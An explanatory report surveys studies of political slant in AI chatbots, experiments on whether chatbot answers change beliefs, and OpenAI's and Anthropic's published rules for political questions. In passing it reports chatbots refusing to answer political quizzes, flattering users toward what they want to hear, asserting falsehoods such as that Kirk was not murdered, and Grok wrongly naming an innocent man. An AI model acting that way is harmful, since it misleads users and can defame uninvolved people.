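In May 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford published the largest study of perceived slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The topics included the death penalty, transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. The researchers also asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of those questions.

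Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers without being told which models wrote them. For each pair, participants said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and in which direction any bias leaned, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The study collected 180,126 judgments, or about 18 per person.

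On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Republicans also saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and both parties rated xAI's models as the second most slanted. Across all participants, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

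Participants saw a left slant in OpenAI's o3 that was consistent across topics but not large. They perceived a left lean on 27 of the 30 topics and no lean on the other three, but the model's average score was −0.17. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a perceived left lean on six topics, a right lean on three and none on 21. If the researchers counted each judgment as −1 for left, 0 for neutral and 1 for right, "left" judgments of o3 outnumbered "right" ones by only 17 percentage points, so many individual judgments must have been "neutral" or "right".

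Some of the answers help explain why Democrats noticed the lean too. Asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing it because "human life is always valuable". It did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. A Democrat might agree with the whole answer and still recognise it as a left-wing argument. Participants were also looking for bias, had another answer to compare, and weren't trying to win an argument.

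The questions mostly concerned values, so the results don't show that people find accurate factual statements biased. The results are more relevant to a dispute over which party shares the blame for an attack than to one over who fired the gun. Hall told Harrison that the researchers planned to test questions with clear factual answers. He also said that readers might take even a facts-only tone as a sign of bias.

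When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Participants saw less slant in these answers, and the change was largest among Republicans. Participants also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the models again. Under this instruction, one of Google's models answered a question about the death penalty with strong arguments from both sides and concluded that states "remain divided on its use".

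The same approach could fail badly on a factual claim about a shooting. If voter records list no party for a suspect, an answer that gives equal space to "he was a Republican" and "he was a Democrat" may seem fair but mislead readers. Hall warned that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, and that some facts matter more than appearing neutral.

The researchers repeated the study with five major models available in late summer 2025, and Hall described the results in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Participants again saw a left lean in every model except Gemini. Republicans saw the strongest lean, but Democrats also saw a left lean in three of the five models. Each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the other party did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all thought unslanted answers were best. AI models' judgments of which answers were slanted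 often differed from people's, so asking one chatbot whether another is biased is a poor substitute for asking readers.

Participants judged Grok the most left-leaning of the five models. They didn't know which answers came from Grok, so they could judge only the text, and on these questions Grok tended to make left-wing arguments. Like other models, Grok learned from large amounts of internet text, and changing its instructions afterwards may not shift every answer in the same direction, so its answers won't always match Musk's politics.

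By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right in a New York Times test of its system prompts, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The leftward shift may have contributed to Grok's rating later in the summer, since social issues featured prominently in the original study. On X, however, readers know that an answer comes from Grok, and many associate it with Musk, so they may judge the same text differently.

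### Slant measured by researchers

In June 2026, Schaul reused the questions from the perceived-slant study to test six models for The Washington Post (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek's model was close behind, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and Anthropic said the test did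 not reflect how most people use Claude.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critic's repeat of the test, found similar results with the Post's instructions and very different ones without them. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only the left-leaning side fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to 15.8% when the critic also removed questions with a position few people in either party hold, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38% under the Post's instructions to zero.

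Part of the effect may have come from an instruction not to give "the essay" a title. The critic suspects the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for one side, but the evidence for this was within the margin of error.

An answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Under a stricter standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers in the most favourable version of the test still showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The critic used AI models to score the answers, with manual checks of some. The Post therefore seems to have exaggerated how one-sided the answers are in ordinary use, though the leftward lean it reported does exist.

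The 30-word limit is more realistic for screenshots than for private conversations. Someone who crops a long answer to a sentence or two removes most of the balance and can choose which side to keep. A short answer that the model wrote itself shows which argument the model gives when there is room for only one.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes instead. Researchers at the think tank gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about social and economic issues, and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. They asked each question three times in new chats and recorded the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they repeated up to five times that it had to choose an option.

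Most mainstream chatbots leaned left when they answered. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier research, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused. Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's platform Truth Social, was classified as "outsider left" even though it cited a handful of mostly conservative outlets.

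The right-wing social network Gab built its chatbot Arya to express conservative values, and Arya's results depended even more on the method. It was the most conservative chatbot on both of Brookings' quizzes, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or Arya may choose conservative options from a list but write left-leaning answers of its own.

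Rozado (2025) objects in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that quizzes have their own biases and that people don't normally make chatbots choose from a fixed list. The Brookings researchers acknowledge similar limits, including that a quiz reveals little about long conversations. A chatbot can also lean left on one subject and right on another, as Grok did, and a single left-right score hides this. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a single scale is not enough. The models they tested often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, which is a reason for caution about citing a chatbot as proof that a news report is biased.

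*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) instead gave models 46 questions that real voters had answered in a 2022 election survey, and told the models to pretend to be US voters. Every model landed on the Democratic side of the resulting scale, though Grok models were the most conservative on average. People can therefore cite research to call Grok either left-wing or right-wing.

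| Source | Method | Result for Grok or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | Public ratings of unlabelled answers, published May 2025 | xAI second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Free Systems | Public ratings, late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning of five models |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Voter survey questions | Most conservative on average, but on the Democratic side |
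| Brookings | Two political quizzes, late 2025 | Moved right on one, "establishment liberal" on the other |
| Schaul | Arguments in 30-word answers, June 2026 | Most right-leaning answers of six models, but more left-leaning ones |

None of these tests focused on answers about political violence. Even if a chatbot generally leans left, its answer about a particular killing may be accurate, or it may be wrong in a way that helps the right.

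### The hostile media effect and the machine heuristic

The hostile media effect is the tendency of partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against their own side. Suppose a chatbot writes that police have not established a gunman's motive. A Republican and a Democrat may each think the answer protects the other's side. According to the machine heuristic, both will find the answer more believable because a machine wrote it.

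The ratings of unlabelled answers don't fit either idea very well. If the machine heuristic were strong, people would probably have seen little slant. If the hostile media effect were strong, Democrats should often have seen a right-wing slant where Republicans saw a left-wing one, but the two parties mostly agreed on the direction. Republicans saw more slant, which could reflect a weaker hostile media effect, but they might also be better at noticing left-wing assumptions that Democrats share.

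Most of the answers were not balanced enough to test the hostile media effect properly. Gemini's came closest to neutral on average, but Republicans could have seen a slight left lean and Democrats an equally slight right lean, which would cancel out. People in both parties gave their highest ratings to answers they thought were unslanted, which is stronger evidence against a large effect. Partisans who saw every balanced answer as biased against them would rarely have called one unslanted.

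People become more suspicious of a chatbot when told that it favours the other party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one common belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

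Before the conversation, some participants saw no warning and others read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. One of these groups also saw true information about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever was from the opposing party.

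Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In the group that also saw the photo, it fell by 0.86, a 28% smaller change. The general warning made no detectable difference. Apparently, a warning about bias mattered to people only when the bias was against their party. Those who got the strongest warning also wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, so they weren't just ignoring it.

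Among people who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, which is unsurprising after years of Trump and Musk calling AI "woke". But most people in this group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. After either of the partisan warnings, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that Democrats can become as suspicious as Republicans when given a reason.

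The evidence weakly favours the machine heuristic when readers have no reason to connect a chatbot with a party and its answer seems balanced, but it favours something like the hostile media effect once they think the chatbot is on the other side. An argument over a shooting is usually closer to the second situation, because an opponent has chosen the answer and it often blames the reader's party. With Grok, readers may also have an opinion of Musk. Applying the evidence to these arguments is an inference from calmer settings, because neither the rating study nor the economic conversations involved a recent attack or an opponent using the answer.

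People who tell a pollster that they wouldn't accept an AI bot's verdict may still find a particular answer convincing because it contains a good argument or a fact they can check. Polls showing low trust therefore don't prove that citing a chatbot never works. ChatGPT's success in changing minds doesn't prove the machine heuristic either, because the experiment had no human making the same arguments for comparison.

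### Answers quoted as proof of bias

Some people cite a chatbot's answer because they think it is wrong. In November 2026 the conservative site PJ Media published *Putting the 'Artificial' in AI* (Downey, 2026), subtitled "Guess Who It Blames for Terror Attacks". The site's description of the article refers to "AI biases in attributing causes of terror attacks", and the keywords include Google AI, Grok, Islamic terrorism and right-wing extremism. The subtitle presents an answer about terrorism as evidence about the AI that wrote it, as the Washington Free Beacon did with ChatGPT's claim that left-wing assassinations are rare.

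A chatbot's answer about which extremists have killed more people can look biased and still be accurate. CSIS counts more people killed in the United States by right-wing attackers than by jihadists over the past decade, but the Cato Institute counts far more killed by Islamists since 1975, so a chatbot could correctly name either group. A critic alleging bias would have to show that the answer used the wrong measure for the question, or that the chatbot regularly chooses measures that favour one side.

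Other conservatives have tried to be more systematic. The Media Research Center, a right-leaning watchdog, has studied whether people should rely on chatbots, and Fox News reported its findings alongside complaints that chatbots depend on left-leaning sources. Such studies can cover more than one striking answer, but critics who expect bias may choose questions that are likely to reveal it.

In October 2026 a user of the conservative forum Free Republic cited an AI answer as a confession. The post, *Why AI Lies to Support the Narrative* (edwinland, 2026), quotes Google's AI on a "Policy Directive" that can override accuracy, with research on genetics and violent crime as an example. The user said they had "pressed" Google about a lie that supported the mainstream narrative, so the AI may have given them the explanation they seemed to want. A chatbot also has no reliable way to observe how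 its company trained it. The user rejected the AI's answer on the original subject but accepted its account of itself, which is harder to check.

The closest comparable example from outside the right concerns race, not political violence or a particular attack. Tangermann and Christian's August 2026 Futurism article, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, presented Google's AI search summaries as evidence of racism. Futurism is a technology site, not a Democratic outlet, but the example does fit a difference that DiGiuseppe and Robison describe, in which Trump and Musk accuse AI of being "woke" while prominent Democrats warn that it can reproduce prejudices in the human writing it learned from.

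Democrats may also have had less reason to complain about answers on political violence, since several of the best-known ones supported their view. Musk's critics could cite Grok's June 2025 answer about violence since 2016 without calling the chatbot biased. The New York Times got the opposite answer using Grok's July instructions, which would have given those critics reason to complain.

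## Experiments on whether a chatbot's answer changes minds

In experiments, chatbots' answers change what people believe, though few Americans tell pollsters that a chatbot's verdict would convince them. *@Grok Is This True?* reports the experiment closest to everyday use on X, with 1,592 US participants. Renault, Mosleh and Rand preregistered their plans before collecting data. Reading a chatbot's fact-check affected the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

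Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. General distrust of AI should have affected reactions to both chatbots, so the cause is probably something specific to Grok, most obviously Musk. The people who ask Perplexity for fact-checks on X are more often Democrats, but this didn't make its answers divisive, so a chatbot used mainly by one party can apparently still be credible to the other.

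When someone tags Grok in a thread, readers can see which chatbot answered. Someone posting a screenshot can instead crop out the name and write only "I asked AI", which may be more persuasive to readers who dislike Musk.

### Chatbots that seem to take a side

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking bots from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to express liberal principles, while the other searched right-leaning outlets and had instructions to express conservative principles. Both cited fact-checking organisations where possible. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, then questioned a bot about each headline and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone used both bots. In the second, participants chose one. The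 left-wing bot was chosen by 89% of liberals, and the right-wing bot by 64% of conservatives.

Both bots changed people's trust in headlines, including among people on the other side. The bots corrected false headlines equally well no matter how far participants thought a bot's politics were from their own. But when a true headline suited the other party, people's trust in it rose less if the bot confirming it also seemed to be on the other side than if the bot seemed moderate. This effect was small and appeared only in the first experiment, but an opponent's screenshot often presents the same combination of an unwelcome fact and an unwelcome source.

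Warning people that a chatbot favours the other party seems to matter more. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34.4% of people who read no warning completely gave up a mistaken economic belief after talking to ChatGPT, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest one. Participants in He's experiment got no warning and had to infer a bot's politics from its sources and wording. In a hostile thread, somebody is likely to accuse the chatbot of bias.

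People also trust a chatbot less when it disagrees with them. Participants in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gave an average trust score of 5.49 to a balanced chatbot, 5.17 to one that reinforced their opinion, and 4.56 to one that opposed it. Still, eight of the people who talked to the opposing chatbot found it useful because of its reasoning.

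### Conversations after two shootings

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether chatbots could change beliefs about two attacks. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and the other 6 to 8 days after Charlie Kirk's killing in September 2025. Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

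Participants described in their own words what they thought had happened. An AI model summarised each description as a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis covers people whose descriptions another model classified as conspiratorial or possibly conspiratorial. There were 472 such people after the Trump shooting and 1,042 after Kirk's death.

Half of the participants then talked with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. Gemini had instructions to persuade them to drop the conspiracy theory. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the attack, with citations to news organisations. The remaining quarter, the control group, debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

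People's confidence in their own theories fell about seven points more after the debunking conversation than in the control group. The table shows how far each belief fell relative to the control group. Each figure for the list is the conversation's advantage over the control minus its advantage over the list.

| Belief (0 to 100) | Trump: conversation | Trump: list | Kirk: conversation | Kirk: list |
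|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own theory | 7.0 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| There are hidden factors behind the attack | 7.6 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Seven points is a moderate change for a conversation of about seven minutes, but most believers didn't become sceptics. Their average score across the conspiracy measures was about 64, so a typical believer would have ended at around 57, still above the midpoint.

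The list is the part of the experiment most like a screenshot, because readers couldn't question it and it wasn't tailored to their reasons. It changed readers' belief in their own theories by only about a point. It did better on trust in the official explanation, where the conversation had no significant advantage after either attack.

In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking conversation before finishing, three quit the one about pets, and nobody quit the list. Costello and colleagues counted those who quit as unchanged. Under much more pessimistic assumptions about them, the debunking conversation's advantage over the list was no longer certain in that experiment, but it held up in the larger Kirk experiment.

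Republicans believed the conspiracy theories more strongly than Democrats at the start, but there was no reliable evidence that the conversations worked better on one party than the other. In the Kirk experiment, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. The researchers also found no effect on support for political violence after Kirk's death, possibly because average support in the control group was only about 12 out of 100.

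### Persuasion with few facts

Both attacks happened after Gemini's training ended, so the researchers gave it a summary of news reports that separated confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions such as the motive. This summary was its only source about the shooting in the Trump experiment, but in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to verify facts.

Almost nothing was publicly known about why the Trump gunman had acted. Costello and colleagues had an AI model classify every sentence Gemini wrote and compared the results with earlier conversations about long-established conspiracy theories. Sentences using facts and logic were 9.7 percentage points less common than in the earlier conversations. Sentences urging caution while so much was unknown were more common (up 7.2 points), as were those recommending credible sources (up 6.2) and those asking open-ended questions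 (up 5.2), such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?"

More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case Gemini argued much as it had about older conspiracy theories, but said more about the harm such theories do. The researchers did not randomly vary these strategies, so nobody knows which ones worked. They suggest that beliefs about a recent event may also be easier to change because people have held them only briefly and have little evidence for them.

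People changed their minds even when Gemini had few facts to offer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to say when a motive is unknown. But the conversations took place several days after each attack, and Gemini was working from a summary that people had checked. A chatbot that answers a tag in the first hour has neither the extra time nor the checked summary. Even with the summary, Gemini wrongly claimed in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these involved people in the main analysis, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

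### Effects one or two months later

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, authorities charged another gunman with trying to assassinate him. Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of the original believers about the new incident. The odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high among those who had talked to Gemini about the first shooting as among the others.

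The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and less encouraging. Researchers asked 872 of the believers about a deadly attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan, which happened 18 days after Kirk's death. The debunking conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among those who had had the conversation, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

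In a further analysis of people whose beliefs about Kirk's death had changed, about 12% of that change was still visible in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in their belief in other conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues call this only suggestive, because something else could have influenced both sets of beliefs. Both follow-ups covered new events or general beliefs, so we can't tell from them whether people had gone back to their original theory about Trump or Kirk.

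### Labels that name AI as the author

People who write "according to ChatGPT" presumably hope the attribution makes their argument more persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such attribution on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert, or named no author.

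The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a gap that chance could easily explain, and 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label. The comparison with no label is closer to an argument on X, where people who don't cite a chatbot usually make the same point without citing anyone. If the machine heuristic gave messages a large boost, it should have appeared here.

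The researchers deliberately chose policies that were not very polarised, and they collected the data in July 2024, when fewer people had an opinion about any particular chatbot. Party made no difference to the label's effect, but older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, got a different result with labels on social media posts. Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans fictional posts in which other Republicans endorsed real statements by Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a fact-check attributed to AI, Community Notes or independent fact-checkers.

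Participants reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of unlabelled posts, and fact-checks of any kind reduced that share by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts the most. Labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives. In a 2020 study, however, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

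These results are compatible if AI seems credible mainly by comparison with institutions readers already distrust. He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Horne that supports this. Among people with little trust in news organisations, warning labels attributed to AI reduced trust in the labelled news more than labels from other sources did. A conservative who rejects anything from a fact-checking site might therefore pay more attention to a chatbot. However, Hegemann measured engagement, and people can decide not to repost something without believing it any less. The labels also came from the platform, not from a political opponent trying to embarrass the reader.

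The Debrief reported on a study in which a label disclosing that AI was involved made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. If the same happened in political arguments, citing a chatbot would help people only when they were wrong.

### Fact-checks that made people less accurate

People also tend to follow a chatbot when it is wrong. The table shows how participants' trust in headlines, measured on a five-point scale, changed in He's two experiments.

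| Bot's verdict | Headline | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Correct | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | True | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Wrong | False | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | True | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| "Unverifiable" | False | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. No group rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so part of each change could come from being asked again. But trust moved in the direction of the bot's verdict whether or not the verdict was right, which is hard to explain unless the bot influenced people's ratings.

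The "unverifiable" verdicts usually lowered trust in headlines, including true ones in the first experiment. This is especially relevant to the first hours after a shooting, when "unverifiable" is often the correct answer. Someone could therefore cast doubt on a true early report by posting a chatbot's accurate statement that it cannot confirm the report.

The chatbots tested by He and colleagues judged most headlines correctly. An older version of ChatGPT did much worse in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023). According to He and colleagues, it labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. Its fact-checks did not necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones and, as the paper's title indicates, could make them worse at it. A chatbot that identifies most false headlines can therefore still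 do harm if it rarely confirms true ones.

### Debaters who found ChatGPT too neutral

None of these experiments let people choose how to use a chatbot in an argument with someone else. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Ronaldo's a poser!*, for which they set up a small online forum where football fans argued over whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo is the better player. They recruited 39 people, mostly students from Hong Kong and mainland China, for 13 sessions. In each session, two opponents took turns posting before a third person joined. Participants could use ChatGPT but no other outside source.

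Many participants found ChatGPT too neutral to be much help in an argument. They told it to act as a "professional debater" or a fan of Messi, or pasted in an opponent's post and asked for a rebuttal. One participant wrote "you are a Messi's hater" in a prompt, and later added swear words by hand because the answers were still too mild. At another participant's request, ChatGPT wrote a poem insulting two opponents by name.

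They also chose which parts of ChatGPT's answers to post. One Ronaldo supporter asked for statistics from both the Spanish league and the Champions League, then posted only the Champions League figures, 140 goals in 183 appearances for Ronaldo and 129 in 163 for Messi. The supporter concluded that Ronaldo was better, although by those figures Messi scored more goals per match (0.79 to 0.77). People can select statistics on political violence in the same way.

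Opponents' posts often began to resemble each other. In one session, the 2016 European Championship final came up six times because people on both sides were feeding each other's posts into ChatGPT and adapting the replies.

Zeng's participants mostly used ChatGPT as a ghostwriter and did not cite it as an authority. Some removed its bullet points and added slang or emojis to suit a forum. The researchers did not measure whether the posts persuaded anyone, and football rivalry has lower stakes than a killing. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a chatbot's balanced answer will stay balanced once someone uses it in an argument. A neutral answer gives a debater little to quote, so some will reword the question until they get an answer they can quote.

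### From private conversations to an opponent's screenshot

There seems to be no published experiment on the situation most relevant here, in which someone publicly posts a chatbot's answer to rebut a political opponent. The existing results may not apply to it.

People talking to Gemini about Kirk's death could raise their own doubts and get replies, which probably explains much of the conversation's advantage over the list of facts. Readers of a screenshot can't question the answer, and can at most ask a chatbot of their own. They also have good reason to suspect the person who posted it, since that person is their opponent and chose the question, the chatbot and how to crop the screenshot. In Costello's experiments, the researchers checked the facts.

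Participants in these experiments could also lower a confidence rating without anyone noticing, while in a thread they would have to back down in front of people on their own side. Some may privately accept an answer that they mock in public, so hostile replies to a screenshot are not good evidence that the answer failed to persuade anyone.

Onlookers may be easier to persuade than the opponent. An onlooker with no strong opinion about a new rumour is more like He's participants, whose trust in a headline changed by nearly one point out of five after a correct verdict. The opponent is more like Costello's believers, whose confidence in their own theory hardly changed after they read a list of facts. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured different things, but it suggests that a screenshot may mainly affect people who read the argument without replying.

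Two studies involve other people, but neither tests whether citing a chatbot's answer in an argument changes minds. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants revised their beliefs after seeing what others in a group had written. Some groups also saw AI-written entries, but nobody was using them to win an argument. Caramancion studied real public corrections that invoked Grok, but counted personal attacks, not changes in belief.

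A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people a thread about a recent attack in which an opponent makes the same correction using a chatbot screenshot, a link to a police statement or only their own words. They could vary the opponent's party and the chatbot's name, then ask committed partisans and undecided readers what they believe. They would need the version in the opponent's own words to tell whether citing the chatbot had any effect beyond that of the correction itself.

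## The rules AI companies have set for political and crime questions

AI companies' published rules mostly cover politics in general rather than crimes specifically. An answer about a disputed shooting can still fall under several of these rules, because it may state facts, assign blame and name a living person.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets different rules for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, a model should rely on evidence from reliable sources. On moral questions, it should usually give relevant context without taking a stance.

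Under these rules, if someone asks ChatGPT whether an attacker was a registered Democrat and whether Democrats are to blame, it should answer the first part from voter records or admit that it doesn't know. It should describe the main views on the second part without choosing one, giving each view attention according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence is. It also shouldn't refuse to answer just because the subject is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising event as a kind of agenda.

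OpenAI's rules for uncertainty matter more for early questions about who committed a crime. The company ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged guess at a gunman's name is better than no answer if it is right, and worse if it is wrong. The ranking doesn't indicate how much worse. The harm of naming an innocent man surely outweighs the benefit of naming the right one a few hours early, so a model should need strong evidence before it names anyone.

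OpenAI also tells models to consider how a wrong answer could harm "the user". That wording doesn't cover the retired banker whom Grok named after Charlie Kirk's death, because he was not the person asking. He is covered by other passages, where OpenAI asks for extra caution when errors could have serious real-world consequences and lists damaging falsehoods about a person among the risks it wants to reduce.

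Users can override some of these rules. ChatGPT should be objective by default, but if a user explicitly asks for the case for one side, it should generally write it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model jokes that it is flipping an imaginary coin and landing on "YES". A screenshot that left out the joke could easily mislead someone into thinking the model had sincerely answered yes.

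Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can have the models argue from a fixed political position. OpenAI acknowledges that people using such a product may not know this. A screenshot from one could therefore show a partisan answer to a neutral question, even if the person posting it did nothing to produce the slant.

### The October 2026 reorganisation

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Many questions about a recent attack are situations of this kind.

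OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This rule targets the kind of drift that *AI Pandering* measured. Care includes considering the circumstances of people affected by an answer, and those people would seem to include someone wrongly accused of a shooting.

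Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new version has several more pages on how a model should use a person's history and other context without overgeneralising from it. That could be difficult with politics. A model that correctly infers someone is a conservative has to use that inference to understand the question without letting it change the facts in the answer.

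Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A disputed killing is often a difficult case because one question about it can mix a fact that anyone can check with a judgment about responsibility.

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed them 79% of the time on average, but did worse on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. The paper tested each company's models against different rules, so the five-point difference doesn't show that Claude was fairer. Both models are now old.

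### OpenAI's test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company measures bias. It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative, with milder and neutral versions in between. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The charged versions are closer than a pollster's questions to what people type in an angry thread.

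GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The grading covered five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Among OpenAI's older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias, and charged liberal questions caused the most.

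OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes responses about recipes, homework and every other subject. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, for example, the rate among political responses could be as high as 1%.

A more serious limitation for questions about crimes is that OpenAI left behaviour related to web search out of the test, because separate systems find and select the sources. Chatbots depend on web search after a shooting, so an answer based on a false rumour could score well if it was calm, didn't express an opinion and mentioned both sides.

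### Anthropic's rules and its constitution

Anthropic's approach relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, he quotes Anthropic's hope that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy".

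The constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, compares Claude's position on political questions with that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. It says Claude should generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people won't like it. For an attack, this would mean reporting what voter records show but not volunteering a view on which party's rhetoric was responsible.

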